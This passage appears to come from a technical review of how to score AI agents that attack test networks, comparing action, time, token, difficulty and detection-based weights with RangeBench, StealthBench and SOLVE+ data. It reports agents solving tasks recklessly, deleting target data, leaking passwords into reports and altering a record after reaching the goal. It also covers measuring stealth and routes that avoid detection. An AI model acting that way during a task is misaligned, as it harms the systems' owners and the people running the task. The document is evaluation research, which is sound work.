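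Agents also have to wait on the practice network, because some attacks only work when a simulated employee does something, and these employees use the network at intervals of up to five minutes. The agent's software cuts off any command after ten minutes, which is long enough to catch such an event. But if a program unexpectedly stops to ask for typed input, the agent loses ten minutes before it gets control back. In the log, the useful wait and the wasted one each appear as a single ten-minute command.

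Tools can take much longer than that. In early trials the agent installed a vulnerability scanner whose database can take up to six hours to update, so Happe and Cito banned the scanner. An edge that uses such a scanner would take a handful of commands but several hours. A reference graph for a two-hour budget should leave that edge out.

A provider's serving speed also affects the total. On the web applications, Liu and colleagues ran three models in the same agent software, Claude Code, with the same limit of 150 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 25 minutes per application, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 45 minutes and GLM-5.1 averaged 75 minutes. The published times do not separate the model's share from the tools', so part of the gap may come from slower commands or longer reasoning. If a provider doubled its serving speed, an agent's time ratio would improve even if its decisions stayed the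 same. Logging the three components separately would let an evaluator recalculate the result for a faster service.

Parallel work can keep an agent's time low while raising its action count. Suppose an agent on the invented network attacks along Route 1 and Route 2 at once. Route 2 reaches the goal after 30 minutes, the minimum, so the agent's time ratio is 1. By then it has taken the 11 actions of Route 2 and at least 2 on Route 1, so its action ratio is at least 13/6, or about 2.2. An agent that tried the same two routes one after the other could take a similar number of actions but far more time.

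Parallel work also complicates the reference optimum. Dijkstra's algorithm adds up the edges of a route, which is right when each step depends on the one before. But if an attack needs a password from one machine and access to another, an attacker can pursue both at once. The time for the pair is then that of the longer job, while the action counts still add up. A reference time that ignored this would be too high, and an agent that worked in parallel could beat it.

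Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours on the company networks, or 14.4 seconds per step. An agent that averages more than that runs out of time before it runs out of steps. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes there, so the time limit probably ended many of its runs. If so, its average is a poor estimate of how long it would have needed.

### When the shortest route is not the fastest

Robotics researchers met the conflict between actions and time in physical form. A robot that stops at each corner and turns on the spot can follow the shortest path exactly, while one that steers through the bend travels further and arrives sooner. The time-based score that Yokoyama and colleagues proposed, success weighted by completion time or SCT, keeps the form of success weighted by path length and replaces metres with seconds. For one run:

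SCT = S × T / max(C, T)

S is again 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest time in which it could have reached the goal.

T depends on what the robot can do. The simulated robots could move at up to 0.25 metres per second and turn at up to 10 degrees per second, and they started each trip facing a given direction. A ready-made map of the floor gives the shortest path but doesn't include the speed limits or starting direction. The researchers therefore wrote a search that places random points in the free space, calculates how long the robot would take to drive between them, and rewires the connections when it finds quicker ones. The search gets closer to the true minimum as it adds points. T is an estimate because the team simplified some of the movements.

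The time and distance scores ranked the robots differently. On the simulated trips that every robot completed, the better of the two curving robots scored 0.94 for time and 0.92 for distance, while the one that turned on the spot scored 0.72 and 0.95. On a real robot in an apartment, over two trips with three trials each, the curving version took 48 seconds on average and travelled 7.0 metres, while the other took 74 seconds and travelled 6.8 metres. The real test was very small, but its results agree with the simulation. Yokoyama and colleagues also mention an earlier score based on the number of actions. It penalises unnecessary turning, but takes its minimum from the shortest path, so it has the same limitation.

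Route 1 of the invented network corresponds to the tight corner, since it takes the fewest actions but twice the minimum time. Evaluators would need the minimum time, T, for each test network to score intrusion agents by SCT or by the plain time ratio. No published evaluation of these agents appears to provide it, so what follows is a proposal.

The evaluators would carry out each edge of the reference graph correctly on the hardware that will host the test and record how long the tools took. They would repeat this several times, because the same scan can take longer on one run than on another. If an edge depends on a simulated user who acts every five minutes, the wait is anything from zero to five minutes, and the evaluators would have to choose between the average of two and a half minutes and the best case of zero. If they used the average, an agent that happened to wait less could score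 below 1.

Time weights would also need a rule for thinking time. A reference that allows none is simple and never changes, but every language-model agent then scores above 1 because it spends time thinking. The reference could instead include a fixed allowance for each action, which makes the time weight partly a count of actions. With 20 seconds per action, Route 1 takes 62 minutes and Route 2 about 34, so Route 2 is still the fastest. Route 1 becomes faster only if thinking takes more than six minutes per action, because Route 2 saves 30 minutes of running time but takes 5 more actions. On a network where every tool finishes in seconds, the allowance would make up most of the total, and the fastest route would usually be the one with the fewest actions.

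The allowance, like the optimum, should be the same for every agent. Yokoyama and colleagues measured all their robots, including one that could not steer through a curve, against the time of the design that could, because they wanted to show how much that limitation slowed it.

### RangeBench

RangeBench is the largest published record of both action count and wall-clock time for agents that attack whole networks. Jiang and colleagues built this benchmark from their 1,148 ranges, which contain 287 different attack chains of three machines each. Every chain appears in four networks that differ only in their background machines, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 machines visible to the agent.

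The researchers tested four models with the same agent software. Each model had one run per range, limited to 300 turns and one hour. With only the entry address and the objective, the best model, Kimi-K3, completed 15.4% of the attacks, and with a map of the network it completed 20.1%. The costs below come from the setting that gave the agents the most information. In that setting they also received the names of the vulnerable services, their publicly catalogued flaws and any passwords they needed, but not working exploits. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

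| Model | Complete attacks | Median tool calls | Median minutes | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 55.7% | 138 | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.2% | 145 | 46.8 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 152 | 48.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 23.5% | 86 | 27.4 | 19.1 |

The models rank in the same order by median calls and by median minutes, with GPT-5.6-Luna lowest and DeepSeek-V4-Pro highest. GPT-5.6-Luna also succeeds least often, and Jiang and colleagues link its low medians to giving up earlier and exploring less on difficult attacks. Among the other three, models that succeed more often use fewer calls and less time. This may have little to do with skill at choosing routes, because the medians include failed runs, and a model that fails more often will tend to have higher medians unless it quits early. A cost ratio would need figures for successful runs alone, which the published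 results do not give.

The two orders agree because the time per call is almost the same for all four models. That is surprising for models that run on remote services of different speeds, and the published results don't break the time down enough to explain it. Each call takes about 19 seconds here, so wall-clock time adds little to the call count. The agreement doesn't show that the two weights are interchangeable on other networks. Each range has one known chain of three exploits, and medians over more than a thousand runs per model would hide a choice between a slow route with few actions and a quick one with many.

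At 19 seconds per call, an agent can make about 190 calls in an hour. If it made one call per turn, 300 turns would take 95 minutes, so a typical run would reach the time limit long before the turn limit. The effect appears when the same chains are placed in larger networks. Each cell gives the median number of calls, then the median minutes.

| Model | About 7 machines | About 12 | About 31 | About 50 | Growth |
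|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 104 / 33.2 | 125 / 40.1 | 151 / 48.4 | 177 / 56.7 | 70% / 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 110 / 34.4 | 133 / 42.2 | 159 / 50.6 | 189 / 60.0 | 72% / 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 114 / 35.7 | 139 / 44.2 | 168 / 53.5 | 198 / 63.7 | 74% / 78% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70 / 19.0 | 80 / 23.0 | 94 / 29.0 | 106 / 35.0 | 51% / 84% |

Success fell by only 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points from the smallest networks to the largest, so the extra machines mainly affected how many calls the agents made. The attack chain is held fixed and doesn't include the extra machines. Unless one of them opens a shorter route, the reference optimum stays the same, and an agent's ratio to it grows by the same percentage as its calls. Kimi-K3's 73 extra calls are then all excess, because the agents had been told which services to attack and an ideal attacker would have ignored everything else. If the chain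 varied, a higher count on a larger network might only mean a longer attack.

GPT-5.6-Luna handled the larger networks best when measured by calls but worst when measured by minutes, because its time per call rose from about 16 seconds to about 20. It was also the only model far from the one-hour limit, so its time had the most room to grow.

Two of the medians are at or above the one-hour limit, 60.0 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 63.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Jiang and colleagues explain that the limit covers only the agent's budgeted execution, whereas the reported time can also include delays at the model's provider and in the testing software, so it may run slightly over. A median of 63.7 minutes also means that at least half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs on the largest networks lasted at least that long. The limit probably ended most of those runs early, so their recorded calls and minutes are lower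 bounds, and the growth of 74% in calls and 78% in minutes probably understates how much more the larger networks required.

The comparison between models has other weaknesses. Each model ran only once per range, so the results don't show how much its calls and minutes vary when it repeats the same attack. Kimi-K3 ran with a randomness setting of 1, the lowest its provider allows, and the others with 0. The researchers did not record the hardware, so nobody can reproduce the minutes exactly. For the success rates, they calculated deliberately cautious error margins of 8 points either way, and 16 points for a difference between two models. The gaps between neighbouring models are 14.5, 5.0 and 12.7 points, all within the 16-point margin. The researchers gave no margins for the median calls and minutes.

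RangeBench could still provide an approximate denominator. While building each range, the researchers had a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent complete the chain using written exploit instructions, and they kept the log. Setting up a candidate range and making the first such attempt took 16.2 minutes on average, while the same model without instructions took a median of 48.5 minutes for its runs. The ratio of about 3 is only rough, since the 16.2 minutes include set-up time and candidates on which the attempt failed. Dividing an agent's calls by the guided run's calls on the same range would be more informative, although the guided run may not have used the fewest calls possible.

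### Tokens and dollars

Tokens and dollars measure how much the agent uses its model. The agent's software typically sends the model the task history again on each turn, so tokens can grow much faster than turns. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 10 turns send 55,000 tokens in total and 100 turns send 5.05 million, about 92 times as many. An agent that packs its commands into a few scripts therefore reduces its token use far more than its command count.

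Dollar cost grows more slowly than token count because providers charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. Over 104 challenges, cached input made up 92% of the tokens and 30% of the $21.38 bill, while output made up 2% of the tokens and 51% of the bill. Two agents with equal token totals can therefore cost very different amounts, and a published total is hard to interpret unless it separates new input, cached input and output.

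When one agent runs on one model, all these measures tend to rise and fall together. In the same study, unsolved challenges took a median of 509 seconds and $0.357, about five times the 96 seconds and $0.073 for solved ones. Success correlated negatively with tool calls (−0.66), dollar cost (−0.61), tokens (−0.59) and time (−0.56), probably because hard challenges take more of everything. The study suggests giving up on a challenge after about 40 tool calls, $0.30 or 300 seconds.

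Wall-clock time and token use can rank models differently. On the company networks that Liu and colleagues built, GLM-5.1 had the longest average time of the six systems, 111 minutes, but the lowest figure in a column headed "Cost (M)", 17.8. Claude Opus 4.7, in the same agent software, averaged 92 minutes and had the highest figure, 40.0. The benchmark's description doesn't define the unit, but it is probably millions of tokens.

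These measures can also diverge within a single agent. The six Active Directory runs all lasted two hours but cost between $9.30 and $35.68. About 94% of the money went to the planner's model, so the total depended mostly on the number and length of the planner's replies, while the executor's hundreds of commands cost little. In an early trial, one command printed a long list of passwords that was of no use to the attack and added $10 to the bill, more than the cheapest full run cost.

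Action count and tool run time are more natural edge weights for the reference graph than tokens or dollars, because the network determines which steps an attack needs and roughly how long the tools run. The dollar cost of an edge also depends on which model reads the output, how much history its software sends along, and what the provider charges that month. An evaluator could fix all three and measure a guided run in dollars, but the baseline would apply only to one product at one date.

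## Exploit difficulty and noise as edge weights

A run's log doesn't record difficulty or noise, so someone has to assign those numbers to each step. The scale they choose and the rule they use to combine the numbers along a route can change which route has the lowest combined weight, even before any agent has run.

### Scoring the difficulty of a step

The easiest numbers to find come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score combines exploitability (what an attacker needs in order to use the flaw) with impact (the damage that follows). Only exploitability relates to difficulty, but some graph models use the whole score. The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes one by Birkholz and colleagues, who subtract each flaw's CVSS score from 10 to get an edge weight, then run Dijkstra's algorithm.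 In such a model, a flaw that is hard to exploit but does great damage can look like an easy step.

*Attack Path Difficulty* (Mézešová, 2017), a master's thesis, leaves out impact and keeps the parts of CVSS that describe the attacker's position, the complexity of the attack, the privileges and user action it requires, the maturity of existing exploit code, and confidence in the reports of the flaw. Mézešová also surveyed security experts to sort attackers into three skill levels, and matched the levels to CVSS values. Mézešová proposes that organisers of cyber exercises award attacking teams points according to the difficulty of their path, which is close to grading an agent.

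*Graphene* (2023), a system that generates attack graphs with AI, sets an edge's weight to the highest exploitability score in the graph minus the score of the node where the edge starts. If the highest score is 10, a route with one edge scoring 8 has a total weight of 2, and a route with two edges scoring 7 each has a total weight of 6. But the paper also defines the shortest path as the one with the highest total score, which here would be the two-edge route, with 14 against 8. The two rules are guaranteed to agree only when the routes have the same number of edges. The formula also gives zero weight to any edge that starts at the most exploitable node. If every edge on the cheapest route had zero weight, the cost ratio would have a zero denominator.

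An edge weight describes a step in a particular network, but a CVSS score describes only a flaw. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* (2025), which presents a system for judging the difficulty of security challenges, argues that nobody can judge how hard the Heartbleed flaw is to exploit without knowing what information the attacker starts with and what they are trying to achieve. The same flaw is harder to use if the attacker can't read the server's source code, or if the flawed program runs under a weak account, so that they must then gain more privileges. Steps that exploit no software flaw, such as logging in with a stolen password, have no CVSS score.

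SOLVE replaces the CVSS score with a structured judgement. Someone who knows the solution rates the expert knowledge required and the difficulty of analysing the code, finding the flaw and writing the exploit. A formula combines these ratings into a score, normally between 0 and 10. Irregular compared the scores with results from a 2023 capture-the-flag competition, in which teams prove a break-in by retrieving a hidden string. Across 16 challenges, the scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in the time to the first solution, both on logarithmic scales. The two competition statistics accounted for 88% of each other's variation, so the scores came fairly close to the best that could be expected. However, the sample is small, and Irregular lists several of the challenges as clear outliers.

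Difficulty can also be scored by the time an expert would need, which is how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates its cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Unlike ratings, hours can be added together, and a four-hour step takes twice as long as a two-hour one. But the hours depend heavily on the person. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took 3.0 hours on average to solve a challenge that intermediate players solved in 1.7, and the standard deviation among the intermediate players was 2.0 hours.

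Times are easier to get from competition records, but these usually give the fastest team's time. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) based its estimates of task length mainly on such times. Peters later agreed with a reader that they don't show how long a typical expert would need. Irregular adds that teams choose when to start a challenge, and that some of the time may go to a long computation that takes no skill.

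Success probability is the scale that Phillips and Swiler converted with a negative logarithm, so that the weights add along a route. Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, derive the probability from CVSS by dividing a flaw's exploitability score by the highest possible one. When a program has several flaws, they calculate the chance that at least one works:

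p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a program has ten flaws and an attacker has a 0.3 chance of exploiting each, the calculation gives a 0.97 chance that at least one works. A step into a program with many hard flaws therefore counts as nearly certain. That is right only if the chances are independent, and an attacker who lacks the skill to exploit one flaw may well lack it for the others. The calculation also treats a normalised score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success, without any check that attacks on such flaws succeed that often.

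Herttuainen and colleagues also repeated their analysis with IronMiner, a Lockheed Martin tool that scores flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them. On a reconstruction of the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, both scoring systems gave the same three machines the highest potential impact, but IronMiner put more weight on several machines deeper in the network. Other assigned numbers affect the results more. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) varies the probability that an attacker can cross a network link. Two flaws rank among the most important when that probability is high and among the least important when it is low.

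### Adding the steps or taking the hardest

Adding up difficulty along a route treats it as effort, which each step requires anew. If difficulty instead measures the skill a step requires, an attacker who can manage a step of difficulty 5 can manage any number of steps of difficulty 2, so only the hardest step determines whether the route is possible. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs* mentions such a reading of exploitability, in which an attacker with enough skill or resources always succeeds.

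In the invented network, Route 1 has edges of difficulty 2 and 5, Route 2 has three edges of difficulty 3, and Route 3 has four of difficulty 2. The last column of the table is based on an attacker's assumed probability of success on each edge, which is 0.9 for difficulty 2, 0.8 for difficulty 3 and 0.4 for difficulty 5.

| | Sum | Hardest step | SOLVE+ formula | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
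| Route 1 | **7** | 5 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| Route 2 | 9 | 3 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Route 3 | 8 | **2** | **3.3** | **0.66** |

The sum favours Route 1, and every other measure favours Route 3. The chance of success can also be written as a sum, of the negative logarithms of the edge probabilities, but it penalises Route 1's one hard edge heavily. The size of the penalty depends on the probability assumed for that edge. If the attacker succeeded on it more than about 73% of the time, Route 1 would have the best chance.

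The SOLVE+ column uses a formula that lies between the sum and the maximum. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scoring system from single challenges to whole attacks. Evaluators divide an attack into steps, give each step a score *s*, and combine the scores of the *n* steps like this:

score = ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

The formula raises *e* to each score before adding, so the highest score dominates. Two steps that both score 3.0 combine to 3.7, whereas steps that score 3.0 and 1.9 combine to 3.2. Subtracting n − 1 removes the contribution of steps that score 0. Irregular then adds as many as two points for the planning needed to coordinate the attack, which the table above leaves out.

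The company's worked example is a ten-step exercise modelled on the Russian espionage group APT29. The hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole attack scores 5.4. Planning accounts for 0.8 of the 2.0-point difference, so the other nine steps together add only about 1.2.

Dijkstra's algorithm can handle all of these rules. For the hardest step, it keeps the larger of the figure so far and the next edge's difficulty instead of adding them. For the SOLVE+ formula, it adds edge weights of e^s − 1 as usual. The route with the lowest sum also has the lowest score, because taking the logarithm doesn't change the order.

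Route 1's score is 1.5 times Route 3's, but its sum of weights is 6 times as large. Irregular describes each point on its scale as a "semi-exponential increase in difficulty", so dividing one score by another understates how much harder the attack is. Ratings from 0 to 10 have a similar problem because a step rated 6 isn't necessarily twice as hard as a step rated 3, so a ratio of hours is easier to defend.

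An agent that fails three times on an edge uses more actions and more time, but the edge is no harder than it was. Counting the edge's difficulty once per attempt would turn it into a weighted count of actions, and under the hardest-step rule, retries on the same edge add nothing. Difficulty therefore fits only the route-choice factor of the cost ratio, not the execution factor. An agent on Route 3 would score 8/7, or 1.14, by the sum, and an agent on Route 1 would score 5/2, or 2.5, by the hardest step, however clumsily either carried out its route.

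### Whose difficulty counts

SOLVE was meant to apply to any solver, human or AI, though Irregular warned that difficulty might differ between people and models. SOLVE+ scores difficulty for humans, and Irregular calls difficulty for models "a less established concept".

Challenges that people rate as harder are still generally harder for models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), most models solved nearly all the easy challenges in a set of 50 and about half to two-thirds of the medium ones. They each solved one to six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one model solved the single expert challenge. The match is looser in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer work. Agents struggled with 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, but also with 44.4% of those that take under half an hour.

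Some mismatches between human difficulty ratings and what agents find difficult depend on the type of task. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that teams of agents found cryptography and forensics easier than people did, and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) harder. If one route in a test network runs through a cryptographic flaw and another through a compiled program, human ratings could misidentify which is easier for an agent. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) notes that human attackers' skills and tools may also lead them to a path other than the shortest.

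Human times and model results differ even more in the size of the gaps between tasks than in the order of the tasks. *AIRTBench* (2025) gives people's average solving time for one challenge as 41.6 hours, while models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. Another challenge took people 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days without a break, and three models each solved it in 10% of their attempts. The human figures probably include nights and other work between opening a challenge and solving it. AISI's suite shows the same effect with cleaner timings. Its six longest tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. These tasks are the heaviest edges in the suite when weighted by expert time, but their weight is close to zero when based on this model's success probability.

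Difficulty for models also changes quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hard tier was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. If "near zero" means 1%, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell from 4.6 to 0.5 within months. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a similar change for people who use AI. Participants with chatbots from August 2025 found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours, but people without cyber expertise can solve them with current agents.

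The choice of weights depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Irregular interprets a SOLVE+ score as an estimate of uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what its user could do alone, and that requires weights based on human difficulty. To find out whether an agent chose the route that was easiest for it, the evaluator would need the agent's own success rate on each edge, measured by starting it many times from the position before that edge. But each agent would then have a different reference optimum, so evaluators could not compare the agents' ratios. One compromise, which no published evaluation appears to have tried, is to measure the success rates of a fixed group of models and publish them with a date. Evaluators could then use the same weights for every agent, although the weights would go out of date.

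### Counting alerts and estimating detection

An evaluator can measure noise by running a detection tool on the test network and counting the alerts each step triggers. The count is easy to repeat, but it depends on the tool and its settings, and a step that leaves plenty of evidence scores zero if no rule matches it. Many test networks have no defences to raise an alert. AISI, for example, describes its ranges as undefended, though it plans to add active defences.

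The ratio is also undefined when the quietest route sets off no alerts, because the reference optimum is then 0. The excess cost still works, because an agent that set off 14 alerts on such a network set off 14 more than necessary.

An alternative edge weight is the probability of detection, which *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) defines as the likelihood that a countermeasure identifies an attack on a target. Evaluators could estimate it by repeating each step and recording how often the defence detects it. Steps that are rarely detected need many repetitions, because even if the defence misses a step 20 times out of 20, the probability of detection could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

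Exploit difficulty and noise don't necessarily add up along a route. For example, if an action has a 0.3 chance of drawing a defender's attention, doing it twice doesn't necessarily raise the chance to 0.6.

| Repetitions | Probabilities added | Independent chances | Same chance throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

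Adding detection probabilities together soon gives a total above 1. If each repetition is an independent chance of detection, the total probability follows the formula that Herttuainen and colleagues use for several flaws, and it levels off below 1. An evaluator can still use addition by giving each step the weight −ln(1 − p), where *p* is its probability of detection. The route with the smallest total weight then has the highest chance of going undetected.

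Repeated alerts are often not independent, though. If the defender's software merges identical alerts, or an analyst has already dismissed the first, the rest add little or nothing. Alerts of different kinds can have the opposite effect, because a defender who would ignore each one alone may recognise the combination.

This affects the reference optimum because Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that an edge's weight doesn't depend on the steps before it. On the invented network, if every step on a route set off the same kind of alert and only the loudest one counted, the noise totals for Routes 1, 2 and 3 would fall from 12, 9 and 4 to 8, 3 and 1. Route 3 would still be the quietest, but the ratio for an agent that followed Route 1 without a mistake would rise from 3 to 8.

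### Why low, medium and high are not enough

Evaluators who have neither alerts nor detection probabilities can still rate each step's noise as low, medium or high. To add up the noise along a route, they must assign a number to each rating, and the ratings determine only the order of those numbers.

Suppose one route has a single high step and another has three medium steps.

| Values for low, medium and high | One high step | Three medium steps | Quieter |
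|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 6 | 6 | 9 | One high step |
| 1, 2 and 8 | 8 | 6 | Three medium steps |

Both scales are consistent with the labels, which give no reason to prefer one over the other. The single high step is quieter whenever high is weighted at less than three times medium.

Some comparisons hold on every scale. If low, medium and high are worth *a*, *b* and *c*, with none of them negative and each at least as large as the one before, the total for a route is:

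a × (all steps) + (b − a) × (steps at medium or above) + (c − b) × (high steps)

Because none of the multipliers can be negative, a route is at least as quiet as another on any scale if it has no more steps in total, no more steps labeled medium or above, and no more steps labeled high. This test can't rank the routes in the table, since one has fewer steps and the other has fewer high steps. An evaluator with only labels could report the comparisons the test settles and leave the rest undecided.

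Even then, the labels give an order but no ratio. A route with one high step is noisier than a route with one medium step on both scales, but it is twice as noisy on one scale and four times as noisy on the other.

### ChainGraph

*Thinking in Graphs* (Dos Santos, 2026) puts such a scale into practice with ChainGraph, which stores an agent's findings in a graph database so that the agent can query it for paths instead of rereading its own history. One query searches for the route that is hardest to detect. Each link between two steps has a detection weight of 1, 3 or 6, for low, medium or high, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total.

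Dos Santos ran the query on a synthetic attack modelled on GOAD, a deliberately vulnerable practice network. It returned a total weight of 16. The running total after each step was 0, 1, 4, 7, 13 and 16, so the links have weights of 1, 3, 3, 6 and 3. The link with the highest weight leads to the step that copies password data from a server that controls the network's accounts.

The query had only one route to choose from. The table of the graph's contents lists six attack steps and five links of the kind the query follows, and the returned path visits all six steps, so it must use all five links. The result shows that the query runs, but not whether the weights can identify a quieter route. Weights of 1, 2 and 8 would have given the same path, with a total of 15.

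The paper also contrasts a short, loud path with a slower, quieter one. Both include the password-copying step, and in the stored sequence the short path is the last part of the long one. Up to that step, the published edge weights give 9 for the short path and 13 for the long one. By the paper's own measure, then, the path it calls loud is the quieter one, partly because its figure leaves out the steps needed to reach its starting point.

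The weights belong to the links between steps, so the first step, which has no link leading to it, adds nothing to the total. Counting it would raise the total to between 17 and 22, depending on its label. An evaluator can include the first step by adding an empty starting position with a link to it, as in the invented network.

Dos Santos wrote the graph by hand, describes the paper's figures as illustrative single-run measurements, and did not compare the weights with the output of any detection tool. ChainGraph doesn't grade agents, but it does show that computing a reference optimum for noise takes little work once the weights exist.

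### Judged conduct in StealthBench

Judges can rate what an agent did instead of estimating what a defender would have seen. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) tested eight models this way on 14 tasks based on 11 failures of discretion by real security agents. They planned 560 runs, five per task for each model. Errors at the model providers spoiled some, and extra rounds to fill the gaps brought the total to 771 usable runs. The agents' instructions did not mention stealth.

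Three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, judged each run. Each judge read the full log and a description of the kind of failure the task was designed to test, then gave a pass or fail verdict and a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect conduct. The majority decided the verdict, and the panel's score was the average of the three.

Dawson and Wood derive three measures from this. The safe success rate is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task and passed the panel. The reckless solve rate is the share in which it solved the task but failed the panel, so the two add up to the overall solve rate. Stealth@Solve is the average panel score over solved runs. The last column of the table is calculated from their per-task results, with every task weighted equally.

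| Model | Runs | Solved | Safe success | Reckless solves | Stealth@Solve | Safe success, tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 81.2% | 53.8% | 27.4% | 0.656 | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 91.9% | 52.5% | 39.4% | 0.578 | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 86.6% | 50.4% | 36.1% | 0.558 | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 65.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 0.611 | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 47.1% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.822 | 40% |
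| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 58.6% | 35.7% | 22.9% | 0.601 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 63.8% | 34.8% | 29.0% | 0.540 | 34% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 40.9% | 34.8% | 6.1% | 0.843 | 30% |

No model completed more than 54% of its runs both successfully and discreetly. The models had unequal numbers of runs, and the extra runs were not spread evenly across the tasks. Kimi K3, for instance, had one valid run on a task that no model solved discreetly and ten on some of the easier ones. This biases the comparison, although Dawson and Wood say it doesn't because every figure is a rate. If every task counts equally, Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra shrinks from 14 points to 5, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro both overtake Qwen 3.7 Plus.

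Across these eight models, solve rate and Stealth@Solve have a correlation of −0.74, although the researchers conclude that solving tasks and staying discreet are largely independent. The models that solved more tended to be less discreet when they succeeded, perhaps partly because of which tasks they solved. On three tasks, almost every solution by any model was discreet. Those tasks account for at least 24 of Trinity's 47 solutions but only 30 of GLM 5.2's 103. On another task, the models succeeded in 70.4% of runs and never passed the panel. An average over solved runs favours a model that solves only the tasks with an obvious quiet solution, just as an average cost ratio over successes favours an agent that finishes only the easy ones.

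Although the question is subjective, the judges were unanimous on 87.9% of the 770 runs that all three judged, and split two to one on the rest. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.834. Dawson and Wood report that the splits were typically about noise. For example, when an agent requested one page after another at a moderate rate, one judge might see ordinary exploration and another unnecessary noise. Dawson and Wood do not publish an agreement rate for noise alone, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how reliable these judges would be as a source of noise weights.

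The judges' agreement also doesn't show that their verdicts are accurate, because they could share a blind spot. All three were among the eight models under test, although they did not see which model had produced a log. Dawson and Wood have yet to compare the verdicts with those of human experts or with the alerts of a detection tool. The test software may also have provoked some of the bad conduct, because it cut off any command after 30 seconds, while some tasks had rate limits that required a 60-second wait.

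StealthBench covers more than the noise an edge weight would represent. Its six categories of failure include setting off monitoring systems and taking unnecessary actions, but also deleting a target's data and leaking passwords into reports. Deleting data is serious whether or not anyone notices, so an evaluator who wants to measure noise alone would have to judge deletions separately.

The logs also give a reason to keep counting noise after the agent reaches its goal, even though it makes sense to stop counting actions and time there. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the hidden string with a harmless request and then altered an existing record anyway. Defenders can see such a change just as well after the goal as before it, but a count that stopped at the goal would leave it out.

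StealthBench gives each run a single score, so its results can't be used directly as edge weights. Dawson and Wood list scores for single actions as future work. An evaluator could already ask a panel to rate each edge of the reference graph from a log of its correct execution. This would cost little, since the 2,310 verdicts in StealthBench cost about $62. But the judges would rate on a scale from 0 to 1 with no unit, so adding their ratings along a route would raise the same question as adding the values of low, medium and high.

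Difficulty and noise can also overlap. In SOLVE+, a step's difficulty score has a component for operational security, which includes staying hidden from defenders. In the APT29 example, most of the 0.8 points for a simple data collection step come from that component. An evaluator who used the full SOLVE+ score for difficulty and a separate weight for noise would count stealth twice. Irregular also plots the step scores without operational security, and those are the ones to use alongside a noise weight.

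## How the cheapest reference route is found and how it can be wrong

Once every edge of the reference graph has a weight, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest route in that graph exactly. But the graph is only the evaluators' description of the network, so if it leaves out a way in or includes one that doesn't work, the reference optimum can be wrong, along with every cost ratio that depends on it.

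### What the reference guarantees

The reference route may be an optimum proven over a complete graph, the best route the designers know of, or just one route that someone has shown to work. If a run costs twice as much as a proven optimum, half its cost was unnecessary, but if the reference is only a working route, the unnecessary share may be much larger because a cheaper route could exist.

On a small network, evaluators can prove which route is optimal by listing and comparing every route. Enoch and colleagues do this for a model network on which their software lists three routes to the target, two with four hops and one with three. The list may be incomplete. One of the four-hop routes enters through a different machine from the three-hop route, then reaches a machine from which the three-hop route goes straight to the target. Joining the start of that four-hop route to the end of the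 three-hop route gives another three-hop route, which isn't on the list. Either a condition that the list doesn't show rules it out, or the software missed it. The minimum is three hops in both cases.

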